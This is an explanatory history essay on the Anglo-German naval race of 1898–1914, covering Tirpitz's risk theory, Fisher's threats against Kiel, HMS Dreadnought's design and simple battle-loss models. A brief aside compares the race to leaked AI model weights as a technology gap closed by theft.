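# The Anglo-German naval race, 1898–1914: closing a gap in one decisive technology, the risk of war, and leaked AI capability

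## The naval race and the question it is used to answer

The Anglo-German naval race was a contest in warship building between Britain, the leading sea power, and the German Empire. It began in 1898, when Germany passed a law to build a battle fleet, and was largely over by the time the two countries went to war in August 1914. Each side measured itself against the other in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the largest warships afloat. These took two or three years to build, so each government could foresee, or believed it could, how strong its rival would be.

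Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office in Berlin, planned the German side of the race. The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed his first Navy Law in March 1898 and a second, which doubled the intended fleet, in June 1900. The historian Dirk Bönker writes in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that the aim was two German capital ships for every three British. A fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz expected it to make Britain accept Germany as an equal among empires.

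Britain changed the race in February 1906 by launching HMS *Dreadnought*, which had many heavy guns of a single calibre. Earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. The new type, named after the ship, made these pre-dreadnoughts worth much less, and Britain had far more of them than Germany did. Germany adopted the new type under an amended law of 1906, and another amendment in 1908 raised its building rate to four capital ships a year. In March 1909, suspicion that German yards were secretly building ahead of schedule set off a scare in Britain, and the government responded with a very large building programme. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to seek a settlement but failed to reach one.

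When war broke out, Britain had forty-five dreadnoughts in service or under construction, and Germany had twenty-six. Germany's target of two-thirds of Britain's strength would have required thirty, so it was still short in the type of ship that now mattered most. Bönker thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it started. He does not think it caused the decision for war in 1914, though he blames it for much of the distrust that left diplomats so little room to negotiate. The order of events matters for every argument based on the case. Germany first narrowed Britain's lead, Britain then outbuilt Germany, and the war came later.

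### What the fleet did for Britain

Britain could not feed itself. It had opened its market to foreign grain in the 1840s, while Germany taxed imports from 1879 to protect its farmers. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, put home production on the eve of the war at 35 per cent of Britain's food needs and 80 per cent of Germany's. Britain was most vulnerable in its supply of bread, since Britain and Ireland grew only a fifth of the wheat they ate but produced three-fifths of their meat and bacon, according to 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2025).

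A Royal Commission on food in wartime reported in 1905 that the country normally held about seven weeks' supply of wheat and flour. The Spectator, summarising the report that August, repeated its warning of a serious fall in food imports in a war, "if not of actual famine". The commissioners recommended an experiment in storing grain, but they leaned towards compensating shippers for wartime losses at public expense. That plan made sense only if the navy could get most of the ships through.

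The war partly tested these fears. The Allies and neutrals lost more than 850,000 tons of shipping to German submarines and other hazards of war in April 1917 alone, yet Broadberry and Vonyó find that average food consumption in Britain barely fell. The Admiralty organised convoys, farmers ploughed up pasture for grain, and the government took control of most of the food supply. But Britain's battle fleet remained undefeated, and the convoys could hardly have sailed if Britain had lost command of the surface. The wartime record therefore does not show that the pre-war worry about the battle fleet was foolish.

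Besides food, Britain imported cotton and ores by sea, and it shipped exports to pay for them. The navy also held together an empire spread over several oceans. In a memorandum of January 1907, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe argued more broadly that Britain's survival as an independent state was "inseparably bound up with the possession of preponderant sea power" (Crowe, 1907, *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*). Preponderance here means being much stronger than a rival, while parity means being about equal.

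Britain also depended on its fleet to prevent invasion, because it had no mass army like those of the continental powers. A draft memo of February 1900 from the Imperial Naval Office, which appears in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), names two British weaknesses. One was maritime trade, which German planners thought they could not attack because Germany lacked the overseas bases and cruisers. The other was that Britain had no army to defend the country if the home fleet lost a battle, and the planners proposed building a fleet to exploit this.

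### Why the North Sea

A fleet the size of Germany's on the other side of the Atlantic would have worried the British government much less. It could have threatened colonies and shipping, but it would have been thousands of miles from Britain, with no large army beside it ready to cross. The German fleet was just across the North Sea, and Germany had what Arthur Lee, a Conservative member of Parliament, called "the most efficient army in the whole world".

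Lee was speaking in the naval debate of 29 March 1909, recorded in Hansard (1909). He also explained that the two-power standard, the British rule that the Royal Navy should be stronger than the next two navies combined, existed because Britain might have to fight two countries at once in different seas. A German fleet concentrated in home waters could then tie down nearly all of Britain's modern ships, and the remaining ships would have to face the second enemy and guard everything else. Lee pointed out that, according to the preamble to the German navy law, Germany did not need to equal the greatest sea power, because that power would not generally be able to concentrate all its forces against Germany.

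Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, replied for the government in the same debate. He disagreed with Lee about how many ships to order but agreed about what was at stake. "Our Navy to us is what their Army is to them," he told the House. He argued that the British fleet, however superior, could not endanger Germany's independence, because the British army was too small to do anything on German soil unaided. But if Germany became superior at sea, with its army as it was, Britain's existence would be in question.

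Grey's argument was self-interested, and he said little about what a superior British fleet could do to German trade. Britain blockaded Germany during the war, and Germans went badly short of food. But Broadberry and Vonyó attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the blockade. They attribute most of the rest to a collapse of farming in Germany, which drew too much out of its civilian economy for the war effort. Grey's asymmetry therefore holds up fairly well, and it means that counting ships isn't enough to measure the danger, because the two countries would not have been equally safe even with equal fleets.

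### Two claims about equality and war

During the Cold War, Bönker notes, people used the naval race as a lesson in where arms races lead. More recently, commentators have applied it to the United States and China, although LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry?* objects that the history they rely on is dated. Their citations tend to trace back to Arthur Marder, an American historian whose books of 1940 and 1961 put the German threat and the dreadnought at the centre of British policy. Many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany mattered less to that policy. So some of the disagreement about what the race proves comes from disagreement about what happened.

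The analogies rest on two opposed claims about power and war. The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* presents both.

According to power transition theory, war becomes more likely as two rivals approach parity. In this theory, a leading state has arranged international affairs largely to suit itself. A rising state may dislike the arrangement, but it puts up with it while it is too weak to change it by force. As it grows, its chances in a war improve, and near parity it may judge that it could win. The leader can see the same trend and may start a preventive war, which is a war started by a state that expects to be weaker later. On this view, the leader should keep its large lead and offer the challenger concessions in proportion to its growing strength, so that the challenger has less to resent.

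The reasoning about the challenger has a gap. A state that is still gaining would usually do better to wait, since its odds will be better next year. The danger from the challenger should therefore be greatest once it has stopped gaining, or expects to stop, while the danger from the leader should come earlier, when it still has a lead to use.

Those who believe in the balance of power expect the reverse. No world government protects countries from one another, so each depends on its own arms and those of its allies. A state far stronger than its neighbours can attack or threaten them at little risk to itself, and sooner or later it will be tempted. The same state holds back against an equal, because the war would be long and expensive and it might lose. On this view, peace requires parity, and a country that is behind should arm or find allies until it has caught up.

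Both governments in the naval race used versions of this second argument, and neither applied it consistently. Crowe wrote that the only check on a predominant state had always been an equally formidable rival or a league of several countries. He applied this rule to the continent, but at sea he wanted British preponderance, arguing that other nations would tolerate a dominant navy so long as its owner respected their independence and kept its markets open. The German planners of 1900 believed that a strong battle fleet would secure the peace, but did not consider whether it would make Britain feel safer.

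Balance-of-power and power transition theorists both accept that near parity makes the outcome of a war hard to predict. They disagree about whether that uncertainty makes leaders cautious or lets each side persuade itself that it would win. Balance-of-power theorists also think that lopsided power tempts the strong to attack, whereas power transition theorists expect the weak to give way without a fight, though the result may be unjust. Logic alone does not settle either disagreement, and the evidence is not much clearer, since the textbook's own quick tests favoured one theory or the other depending on how its author arranged the data.

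### Overall power, one weapon, and what people believed

Arguments from the naval race often conflate a gap in overall national power, a gap in one weapon, and what people at the time believed about either gap.

Power transition theory is about national power as a whole. Researchers most often measure this with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which *The Balance of Power and War* describes as a country's share of the world total in six things: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The index does not count battleships, so a country could double its fleet and barely change its score, except through the added military spending and personnel. Two countries could also have equal scores while one of them had almost no navy.

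The race was about one weapon. Germany was behind Britain at sea but already had the stronger army. The dreadnought made the gap at sea unusually open to change. According to Hansard, Grey told the Commons that the completed German programme would amount to a fleet of thirty-three dreadnoughts, more powerful than any the world had yet seen, and that Britain would have to rebuild its whole fleet to meet it. A challenger can gain ground quickly in a single technology when a new design devalues the old stock, which does not happen with steel output or population.

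Beliefs about the gap did not track its actual size. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled that the British at first did not take his programme seriously because they thought German technology underdeveloped and the budget too small, though he was writing after a lost war and had a reputation to defend. Bönker explains the slow reaction more simply, saying that the Admiralty was more concerned with France and Russia until well after 1906. By March 1909, members of Parliament were crediting German yards with more ships than the German government admitted to planning. Grey said in that month's debate that the public increasingly judged the prospects of peace by the two countries' naval spending. He also reported a fear in Germany of British attack, which he called "a most wild apprehension". A government that fears attack may strike first whether or not the fear is well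 founded, so we cannot judge from ship counts alone how near the two countries were to war.

These distinctions are also why the case comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. A thief could therefore close a gap in one important technology at once, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that China could gain leading systems this way. The theft would not change the rest of the balance, including what CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as China's large and growing deficit in computing power.

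## Germany's plan to build against Britain, 1898–1905

When Tirpitz took over the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, Germany was hardly a sea power. In *The German Fleet* (1915), Archibald Hurd lists fourteen German battleships at about that date, against fifty-four British, twenty-nine French and fifteen Russian. He rates only four of the fourteen as first-class, and he thinks even those were coast-defence ships, because they carried 680 tons of coal while a British battleship of the time could carry 1,850. Hurd was a British journalist writing in wartime and was close to the admiral who ran the Royal Navy from 1904, so his remarks on German motives deserve more caution than his ship lists.

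Tirpitz had settled on battleships before he took office. Kaiser Wilhelm II at first leaned towards cruisers, which could show the flag and raid merchant ships all over the world. According to *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, Tirpitz wrote to Admiral von Stosch in February 1896 that such raiders would have little chance against Britain, because without overseas bases they would soon fall to the British. That left a battle fleet, which Germany would have to keep together in the North Sea.

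### Nineteen battleships, then thirty-eight

The Navy Law of 1898 fixed the fleet at nineteen battleships: two squadrons of eight, a flagship and two in reserve. Twelve existing ships, some of them old, counted towards the total, and the Reichstag gave the navy six years to build the other seven. The law of June 1900 raised the number to thirty-eight, made up of four squadrons of eight, two flagships and four in reserve. The yards were to finish the last of them by about 1920.

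Both laws also required the navy to replace each battleship after twenty-five years. Hurd explains that the laws measured this period from the first payment for the old ship to the first payment for its successor, so they set the date of every replacement. Maintaining thirty-eight battleships therefore meant ordering about three every two years, indefinitely. The law of 1900 also provided for fourteen large cruisers, each to be replaced after twenty years, which brought the long-run rate to a little over two large ships a year.

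According to the historian Ivo Nikolai Lambi, Tirpitz wanted to build three large ships a year permanently, but the 1900 law would have let the rate fall to two in 1906. As early as 1901–1902, he had said that he would introduce another bill. Building three ships a year, each lasting twenty years, would produce a standing fleet of sixty. The amendments of 1906 and 1908 brought Germany almost exactly to this target by adding six large cruisers and cutting the life of a battleship to twenty years.

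He wanted all this in a statute because his predecessor, Admiral von Hollmann, had to ask the Reichstag for ships every year, and it repeatedly cut his requests. Hurd says the outcome often depended on relations between the government and the main parties over unrelated questions. German shipyards and makers of armour plate also needed steady orders before they would invest in slips and machinery that could only be used for warships. Under the new law the Reichstag still voted the naval budget each year, but it could not refuse the money without breaking its own statute.

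Opponents objected that the bill gave up control of spending, the one real defence of parliament's rights. Eugen Richter, a liberal deputy, predicted that if Germany meant to become a serious naval power, so small a fleet would not be enough and the building would never end. The Reichstag passed the bill by 212 votes to 139. Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured its budget committee that nobody intended to submit a new plan, but the government announced one before the year ended. Meanwhile, war had begun between Britain and the Boer republics in South Africa. In January 1900 British cruisers stopped German mail steamers off the African coast, and Tirpitz used the public anger to get his fleet doubled.

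The statute also had a drawback for Germany, because the British could read in it how large the fleet would be and roughly when it would be ready. They also knew that the Reichstag could not easily reverse the plan. In November 1901 Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the navy), told the cabinet that German naval policy was "definite and persistent".

### The risk theory

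In an explanatory memorandum defending the 1900 bill, Tirpitz's office argued that Germany needed a battle fleet so strong that war would endanger the world position of even the greatest sea power. The fleet did not need to be as large as Britain's, the office argued, because Britain could not usually concentrate its whole navy, a reason Lee later gave the Commons. Even if Britain did so and won, its losses would leave it too weak to protect its position.

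In this plan, known as the risk theory, most of the threat to Britain came from other countries. Germany would damage the British fleet, and then a third navy, most obviously the French or the Russian, would take advantage. Germany was therefore relying on fleets it did not control, and on those countries remaining hostile to Britain.

The planners were bolder in private. In a draft memo of February 1900 (German History in Documents and Images), they expected the German battle fleet to rise from one-third to two-thirds of Britain's strength. They thought Britain could not keep its lead by building more, because a large fleet needs many new ships just to replace old ones. They estimated that by 1920 Britain would have to build replacements amounting to nearly three times the whole German fleet of the 1898 law. They expected to make up for the remaining difference in tonnage through better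 training and Germany's practice of keeping two-thirds of its battle fleet in commission, twice the British proportion. They also counted on Britain having trouble finding recruits.

The draft relied on Britain's fear of invasion, so it did not need a third country's navy. Britain had reason to suspect the public version, because it could not tell from the ships whether the German fleet could only damage the British navy while losing, which would make it a deterrent, or might win, which would threaten Britain's existence.

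According to the naval historian Matthew Seligmann, the Germans calculated that if their finished programme gave them sixty battleships, Britain would need at least ninety to be certain of winning. Tirpitz believed that the British government could not pay for ninety, and could not man them even if it did. Seligmann concludes that the calculation was wrong, and that Britain built both more ships and better ones. The Germans had compared the burdens on the two navies without properly comparing each country's ability to carry them. Britain had more ships to replace, but it also had the larger shipbuilding industry and, as the next decade showed, a government more able to raise taxes to pay for them.

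### Ninety ships against sixty

A simple model gives a rough idea of the losses Britain would have suffered if it had built its ninety ships and then fought. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the model in 1914, too late for Tirpitz to have used it.

Let B and G be the numbers of British and German ships still fighting, and let every ship put enemy ships out of action at the same rate, k. British losses then depend on how many Germans are firing, and German losses on how many British are:

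dB/dt = −kG and dG/dt = −kB

It follows that B² − G² stays the same throughout the battle. A fleet's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the square of its number of ships, because a larger fleet fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. At the start, 90² − 60² = 8,100 − 3,600 = 4,500. When Germany has no ships left, G is 0, so B² is 4,500 and B is about 67. Britain has lost about 23 ships and Germany all 60.

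Naval officers of the period commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. In Lanchester's model, such a fleet has four-ninths of its opponent's strength and loses badly.

Whether 67 surviving battleships would have been too few for Britain depends on the other navies it might have faced. Hurd's list gives France and Russia 44 battleships of all ages between them, so Britain would still have outnumbered the two combined by about three to two. The comparison is rough, because both countries would probably have had more and newer ships by the time Germany had 60. Britain would no longer have had a comfortable margin, but it would hardly have lost its place as the leading sea power.

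The German case looks much better if Britain cannot bring its whole fleet to the battle:

| British ships in the North Sea | British ships elsewhere | Survivors of the battle | British total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| 75 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

With thirty ships left, Britain would have been at the mercy of France and Russia. So the theory depended less on the ratio of two to three than on Britain having to scatter its fleet. Admiral von der Goltz, a former chief of the German naval staff, hoped to exploit this in 1900. Hurd quotes him as saying that Britain would need time to recall its distant squadrons and could never empty every overseas station, while Germany could keep its fleet together and, by mobilising fast, might briefly be superior.

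Better German ships and crews would also have changed the result. If each German ship had been worth one and a half British ones, 52 British ships would have survived instead of 67. Each German ship would have had to be worth two and a quarter British ones for an even fight.

The model assumes that every ship can see and hit every other, and that both sides fight to the last ship, when a beaten fleet would normally run for harbour. It counts damaged ships as permanently lost, although many would be back at sea within months. It omits mines and torpedo boats, which might have favoured the Germans close to their own coast. It also omits the possibility that Britain would keep its fleet away from that coast. Tirpitz assumed that the Royal Navy would have to blockade the German ports at close range, where his fleet could force a battle. Britain could instead close the exits of the North Sea,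 at the Channel and between Scotland and Norway, and leave the German fleet with nobody to fight on its own terms. Tirpitz's theory also depended on France or Russia attacking a weakened Britain to Germany's benefit, which no equation can predict.

### The danger zone

The plan's more immediate weakness was that an unfinished fleet would be too weak to deter Britain but large enough to alarm it, giving Britain a motive to destroy it before it was complete. In his memoirs, *Erinnerungen*, Tirpitz (1919) called this period the *Gefahrenzone*, or danger zone. He had expected it to end in about 1904 or 1905. But it would end only when the German fleet was strong enough relative to Britain's, so each ship Britain added delayed that point.

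Germany would have been safer keeping quiet until the fleet was ready, but Tirpitz needed public support to get money for it, and resentment of Britain was the easiest feeling to arouse. Hurd thought the propaganda used to win that support caused more unease abroad than the navy laws themselves.

In 1807 Britain attacked Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep it out of Napoleon's hands. Many Germans, including some at the top of the government, feared a similar British attack on Kiel, Germany's main Baltic naval base. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became first sea lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, in October 1904, knew of this fear. Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, argues that Fisher set out to use it.

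Within weeks of taking the post, Fisher is supposed to have told King Edward VII over dinner that the navy should go to Kiel, put two British ships alongside each German one and order it to come quietly. "My God Fisher, you must be mad," the king replied. The only record comes from the journalist J. A. Spender, who heard the story from Fisher. But Fisher certainly made some such proposal, because Selborne wrote to Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, about it in December. Selborne was appalled, and wrote that Fisher "meant it".

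Dunley disagrees with Selborne. He has found no study of such an attack in the Admiralty's records, not even a cursory one, and no serious attempt to persuade ministers. Fisher was famously secretive, yet he confided in a journalist he had only just met, which makes sense if he wanted the story to spread. He also sometimes said things he did not believe. In April 1905, during a crisis over Morocco, he warned Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, that a German port on the Moroccan coast would be a vital danger, and he called the crisis a golden opportunity to fight Germany alongside France. He admitted to a Foreign Office official that the danger was "all rot" and that he was going to say it anyway. Lansdowne found the letter amusing and told Balfour that they could not go that fast.

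Some of the evidence fits Selborne's view better. In August 1905 Sir George Clarke, the secretary of the government's defence committee, reported that Fisher had hinted over lunch that he hoped a British cruise in the Baltic would lead to war. Clarke called this very wild talk. Fisher may have been bluffing and also have liked the idea of somebody calling his bluff. But nobody has produced a plan for a surprise strike, and no minister is known to have supported one.

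The Germans took the threat seriously. British newspapers with links to Fisher were openly recommending an attack in the autumn of 1904, though Dunley concedes that the evidence that Fisher prompted them is circumstantial. On Christmas Eve the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans now expected an attack, and he wrote privately the next day that Emperor Wilhelm and the responsible military authorities had believed it too. Wilhelm consulted his army and navy chiefs, who could devise only one plan, to seize Denmark when war broke out and hold the straits into the Baltic. He overruled the chief of the army staff to find troops for it.

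In February 1905 Arthur Lee, then a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy would "get its blow in first", before the enemy had read that war had begun. Hardly anyone in Britain noticed. Wilhelm summoned the British ambassador and said he would probably now face demands to mine the Elbe and enlarge the German fleet. Balfour thought the Germans "ludicrously sensitive". A month earlier, the German ambassador in London had observed that the British did not realise they were feared.

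Dunley considers the policy a success. When Wilhelm accepted French demands over Morocco in early 1906, one reason he gave was that his navy was in no condition for war. He also cited the state of the artillery, so naval weakness only partly explains his decision. The fear also harmed Britain. It pushed Germany towards planning the invasion of a neutral country and seeking an alliance with Russia, which Wilhelm briefly obtained from the tsar in July 1905 before the Russian government backed out. It also gave supporters of the German fleet a strong argument for more ships.

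### Why Britain did not strike

Historians give several reasons why Britain did not attack Germany, most of which reflect Britain's sense of its own strength. Britain was slow to take the German programme seriously, and it had other opponents to think about. In November 1904 its ally Japan was at war with France's ally Russia, and Selborne worried that if Britain found itself fighting France and Russia, Germany might join them. Attacking Germany then would have created the combination he feared. Balfour's government was also close to collapse and absorbed in its own quarrels.

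The Admiralty also saw little reason for a preventive war, because it did not expect Britain to fall behind. In January 1906 it circulated an article, written by Hurd under a pseudonym, arguing that the Royal Navy could beat the German fleet single-handed. That October it called it slightly absurd to worry about Britain's position in 1920, when Germany was due to complete its programme, and refused to indulge in "panic by prophecy". Both documents appear in *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*. Britain could let the German fleet grow because it believed it could build ships faster than Germany, and a country without that capacity would not have had the same choice.

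### Japan, France and Russia

While Germany was building, Britain reached agreements with three other naval powers. Under the alliance of January 1902, Britain and Japan each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one enemy in East Asia, and to join in if it fought two. Both were worried about Russia's advance into Manchuria and Korea. The Entente Cordiale of April 1904 was a colonial bargain and contained no promise to fight. France stopped obstructing Britain in Egypt, and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. The convention with Russia of August 1907 divided Persia into spheres of influence and settled disputes over Afghanistan and Tibet, which made India safer.

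A widely held account is that the German fleet drove Britain into all three, and some evidence from inside the navy supports it. In October 1902 Selborne told the cabinet that the composition of the German fleet made sense only for a war with Britain. Fisher had written to a journalist in November 1901 that the Germans were Britain's natural enemies and that Britain ought to unite with France and Russia. *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* also reports that Fisher's Admiralty proposed a formal alliance with France in January 1906, arguing that Britain would then have only one navy to measure itself against.

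The dates fit this account poorly. Selborne's paper came nine months after the Japanese alliance. Fisher was commanding the Mediterranean fleet when he wrote his letter and had no say in diplomacy. His 1906 proposal came almost two years after the Entente and led to nothing. Bönker, in 1914-1918-online, even treats the realignments as one reason German shipbuilding later became a primary concern of British naval policy.

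The Admiralty was not desperate for relief from France and Russia either. British naval attachés sent home scathing reports on the Russian fleet and said the French navy changed its strategy with every new minister. By 1901 Selborne was confident that Britain could beat the two navies together. But the agreements dealt with the Russian army's threat to India and a series of expensive colonial disputes, and naval confidence did nothing to reduce the threat or the expense.

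Imperial motives are therefore enough to explain the alliance with Japan, and probably most of the agreement with France. The German fleet gave ministers a further reason to want fewer enemies. Selborne had warned in November 1901 that the fleet would put Germany in a commanding position if Britain were at war with France and Russia. Tirpitz had hoped to create this fear, and had assumed that Britain would respond by making concessions to Germany. But Britain could equally well make concessions to France and Russia, whose quarrels with it were over distant territory that could be bargained away.

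After 1904 Germany became a larger factor in Britain's agreements with other powers. In 1905 the German government challenged France over Morocco, hoping to show the French that British friendship was worthless. Instead the British and French navies exchanged visits that summer, and the colonial bargain between the two countries began to turn into a partnership. By the time of the Russian convention, Britain had a foreign secretary, Grey, who wanted Russia's friendship, and Russia had lost a war to Japan and was readier to settle. Concern about Germany played a larger part in that agreement than in the earlier ones, though the concern was about German diplomacy and the German army as well as the fleet.

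Whatever their causes, these changes removed the conditions the risk theory depended on. Japan destroyed most of the Russian navy in 1904 and 1905, and France was no longer a likely enemy. The Admiralty could therefore bring battleships home, and it raised the Channel Fleet to seventeen by adding four from the Mediterranean and five from China.

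## HMS Dreadnought and whether it erased Britain's lead, 1905–1907

The Admiralty had called battleships home, gathering a force in European waters that Germany would not be able to match for years. In October 1905 workers at Portsmouth Dockyard laid the keel of HMS *Dreadnought*, a ship that greatly reduced the military value of those battleships. Fisher had been writing to friends about such a ship since 1901. *Dreadnought* went to sea for its first trials a year and a day after its keel was laid.

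### Ten guns of one size

*Dreadnought* had ten guns with 12-inch bores in five turrets, whereas earlier British battleships usually had four in two turrets. Eight of the ten could fire to the same side. The ship's only other guns were light ones for driving off torpedo boats.

HMS *Lord Nelson*, one of the last two British pre-dreadnoughts, makes a fair comparison because British yards were building it at the same time as *Dreadnought*. History of War's *British Battleship Classes of the First World War* lists *Lord Nelson*'s guns, speed and size, and the naval historian Angus Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, gives the prices quoted for both ships.

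| | *Lord Nelson* | *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|
| 12-inch guns | 4 | 10 |
| 12-inch guns able to fire to one side | 4 | 8 |
| Medium guns | ten 9.2-inch | none |
| Engines | pistons | steam turbines |
| Speed | 18 knots | 21 knots |
| Displacement | about 16,000 tons | 18,120 tons |
| Quoted cost | about £1.5 million | £1.68 million |
| Completed | 1908 | December 1906 |

The additional heavy guns mattered because navies expected to fight at longer distances. By the early 1900s gunnery officers were preparing for ranges of about 6,000 yards, or nearly three and a half miles. A shell takes several seconds to travel that far, and the range keeps changing as both ships move. The officer in charge has to estimate the range, fire, watch where the shells splash and correct his estimate.

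A single splash is a poor guide to the aiming error, because shells from the same gun at the same setting scatter. If they scatter by a distance s, the average of n splashes scatters by s/√n, so four shells fired together locate the error twice as precisely as one. Each 12-inch gun could fire about twice a minute. *Dreadnought* could therefore fire four guns about every fifteen seconds, with the other four reloading in between, while *Lord Nelson* could fire four only about every thirty seconds.

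*Lord Nelson*'s 9.2-inch guns did not make up the difference. A 9.2-inch gun needs a different elevation from a 12-inch gun to reach the same range, and from three miles away their splashes look much alike. An officer who saw a shell fall short could not tell which guns to correct. He could silence one set while he watched the other, but then he lost the benefit of having both. According to Weapons and Warfare, *Lord Nelson*'s designers had already decided that the usual 6-inch guns were of little value at such ranges, but the Admiralty rejected a proposal to fit only heavy guns.

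Torpedoes were also gaining range, which made it more dangerous for a captain to close to a distance where smaller guns were effective. The Russo-Japanese War seemed to confirm that battleships would fight at long range with their heaviest guns. At the Battle of the Yellow Sea in August 1904, battleships fired at each other from as far as 14,000 yards. Captain William Pakenham, a British observer, reported that the 12-inch fire was accurate and powerful and that 10-inch shells went unnoticed by comparison.

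*Dreadnought* was also the first battleship with steam turbines. In a piston engine, steam pushes heavy rods back and forth, and the engine has to convert that motion into rotation. In a turbine, steam blows against blades on the propeller shaft and turns the shaft directly. Fisher's design committee chose turbines in January 1905, partly because they saved 1,100 tons. Turbines also let the ship keep up high speeds over long distances, and it averaged 19 knots on the way home from Trinidad in early 1907. Because *Dreadnought* was three knots faster than most battleships, its captain could decide whether to fight them and at what range.

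*Dreadnought* was no better protected than its predecessors. To save weight, the designers took an inch off the armour belt along the waterline, and when the ship was full of coal the thickest part of the belt lay under water. They also put the mast with the gunnery lookout directly behind a funnel, so hot smoke often blinded the men watching for shell splashes. The ship was therefore a smaller advance in practice than on paper, and later ships of the type could improve on it considerably.

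### A year and a day

Portsmouth dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel on 2 October 1905, launched the hull four months later and began sea trials on 3 October 1906. Ross gives two years as the normal building time for a large British warship. The dockyard saved time by using a small range of standard steel plates and giving the ship priority for guns and turrets. It had also been stockpiling material and preparing parts since May 1905, putting in some 6,000 man-weeks before the official start. The workforce then grew from 1,100 to 3,000, and the men worked 69 hours a week instead of the usual 48.

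No yard could have kept up this pace for a whole fleet, so the record is a poor guide to how fast Britain could build dreadnoughts in quantity. Reginald McKenna, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, gave Parliament a better guide in May 1911, when he put the building time at twenty-four months for a British ship and thirty-six to forty for a German one (Hansard, 1911).

According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, a policy summary that Fisher assembled in January 1907 presented cost-effectiveness as Dreadnought's main advantage. At the quoted prices, Britain got twice as many heavy guns firing to one side for about 12 per cent more money. Sir William White, a former head of the navy's design department, argued in 1906 that the official figure was probably far too low, because the ship could have been built so fast only if the Admiralty had ordered many of the parts under earlier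 budgets.

White also thought the secrecy was pointless. The dockyard screened the slip and tried to suggest that the ship was an ordinary battleship, but he argued that nobody could hide so large a ship from professionals. Rival navies still had the information they needed, so the secrecy only kept it from the British public.

### Whether Britain should have gone first

Critics at the time, and some historians since, have accused Fisher of erasing Britain's naval lead by building Dreadnought, a charge that appears in 1914-1918-online. If only dreadnoughts counted, Britain's older battleships were worth nothing, and Germany could start a new race almost level.

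The Admiralty answered that other countries were about to build such ships anyway, and that Britain could build more of them sooner. The idea was public by 1903, when *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a widely read annual, published the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti's plan for an "ideal" British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns. In a US naval journal that year, the American officer Homer Poundstone proposed a ship with twelve 11-inch guns. Ross thinks it inconceivable that Fisher missed either article.

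Japan laid down the *Satsuma* five months before *Dreadnought* and meant to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but could obtain only four. The United States began designing an all-big-gun battleship in 1904 but was in no hurry. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, it did not lay down the *South Carolina* until December 1906, when *Dreadnought* was entering service. Other navies would therefore have built the new type even if Britain had not, though probably two or three years later.

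The historian John Brooks argued in 2007 that Britain should have used those years. As Ross summarises his case, the Admiralty's long-standing policy was to avoid radical innovations, let another navy take the risk, and then overtake it with faster shipyards. A somewhat improved *Lord Nelson*, he argued, would have kept Britain safe in the meantime and delayed the next round of competition, and delay suited the country that was ahead. Germany's battleships of 1905 give this argument some support, because they were still of the old type, with four 11-inch guns on 13,040 tons, according to McKenna's figures in Hansard (1909).

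Ross replies that Brooks leaves out the other half of Fisher's programme. In the same year as *Dreadnought*, Britain ordered three ships of the *Invincible* class, the first battlecruisers. Each carried eight 12-inch battleship guns and sacrificed armour for a speed of 25 knots. Beside them, an improved *Lord Nelson* would have looked slow and weakly armed from the day it entered service. To delay the race, Britain would have had to give up the battlecruisers as well. Ross adds that stopping large orders altogether would not have solved the problem, because British yards could build quickly only if they had regular work.

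Britain's fast shipyards made it safer to wait, since Britain could have caught up with an American or Japanese lead within a couple of years, but they also made going first more advantageous, because the head start would last longer. After the war, Fisher's admirers claimed a further benefit. The 1919 article *Secret History of the Dreadnought* (Papers Past) argued that Germany had to dredge its harbours and widen the Kiel Canal before it could use such large ships.

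Britain did have a head start. In late 1909, *Naval Notes*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported that Britain had seven all-big-gun ships in commission, while no other nation had finished one. Germany had several under construction by then, so the advantage was temporary.

### A formula for the reset

The argument turns on how much an old battleship was still worth. Let D be a country's number of dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers, and P its number of pre-dreadnoughts, and let w be the value of one old ship measured in new ones. With B for Britain and G for Germany, the British lead is:

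(D_B + wP_B) / (D_G + wP_G)

If w is 1, the new type changed nothing, and if w is 0, the old ships are worthless, as Fisher's critics feared. Britain's combined lead always lies between its lead in new ships, D_B/D_G, and its lead in old ones, P_B/P_G. As w falls, the combined lead moves towards the lead in new ships, so devaluing the old ships hurts Britain only if its lead is smaller in new ships than in old ones.

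The Admiralty confirmed in Hansard (1904) that Britain had laid down fifty battleships between 1889 and February 1904, and Germany twenty-seven. Neither country yet had a dreadnought, so w cancels out and Britain's lead is 50/27, or 1.85.

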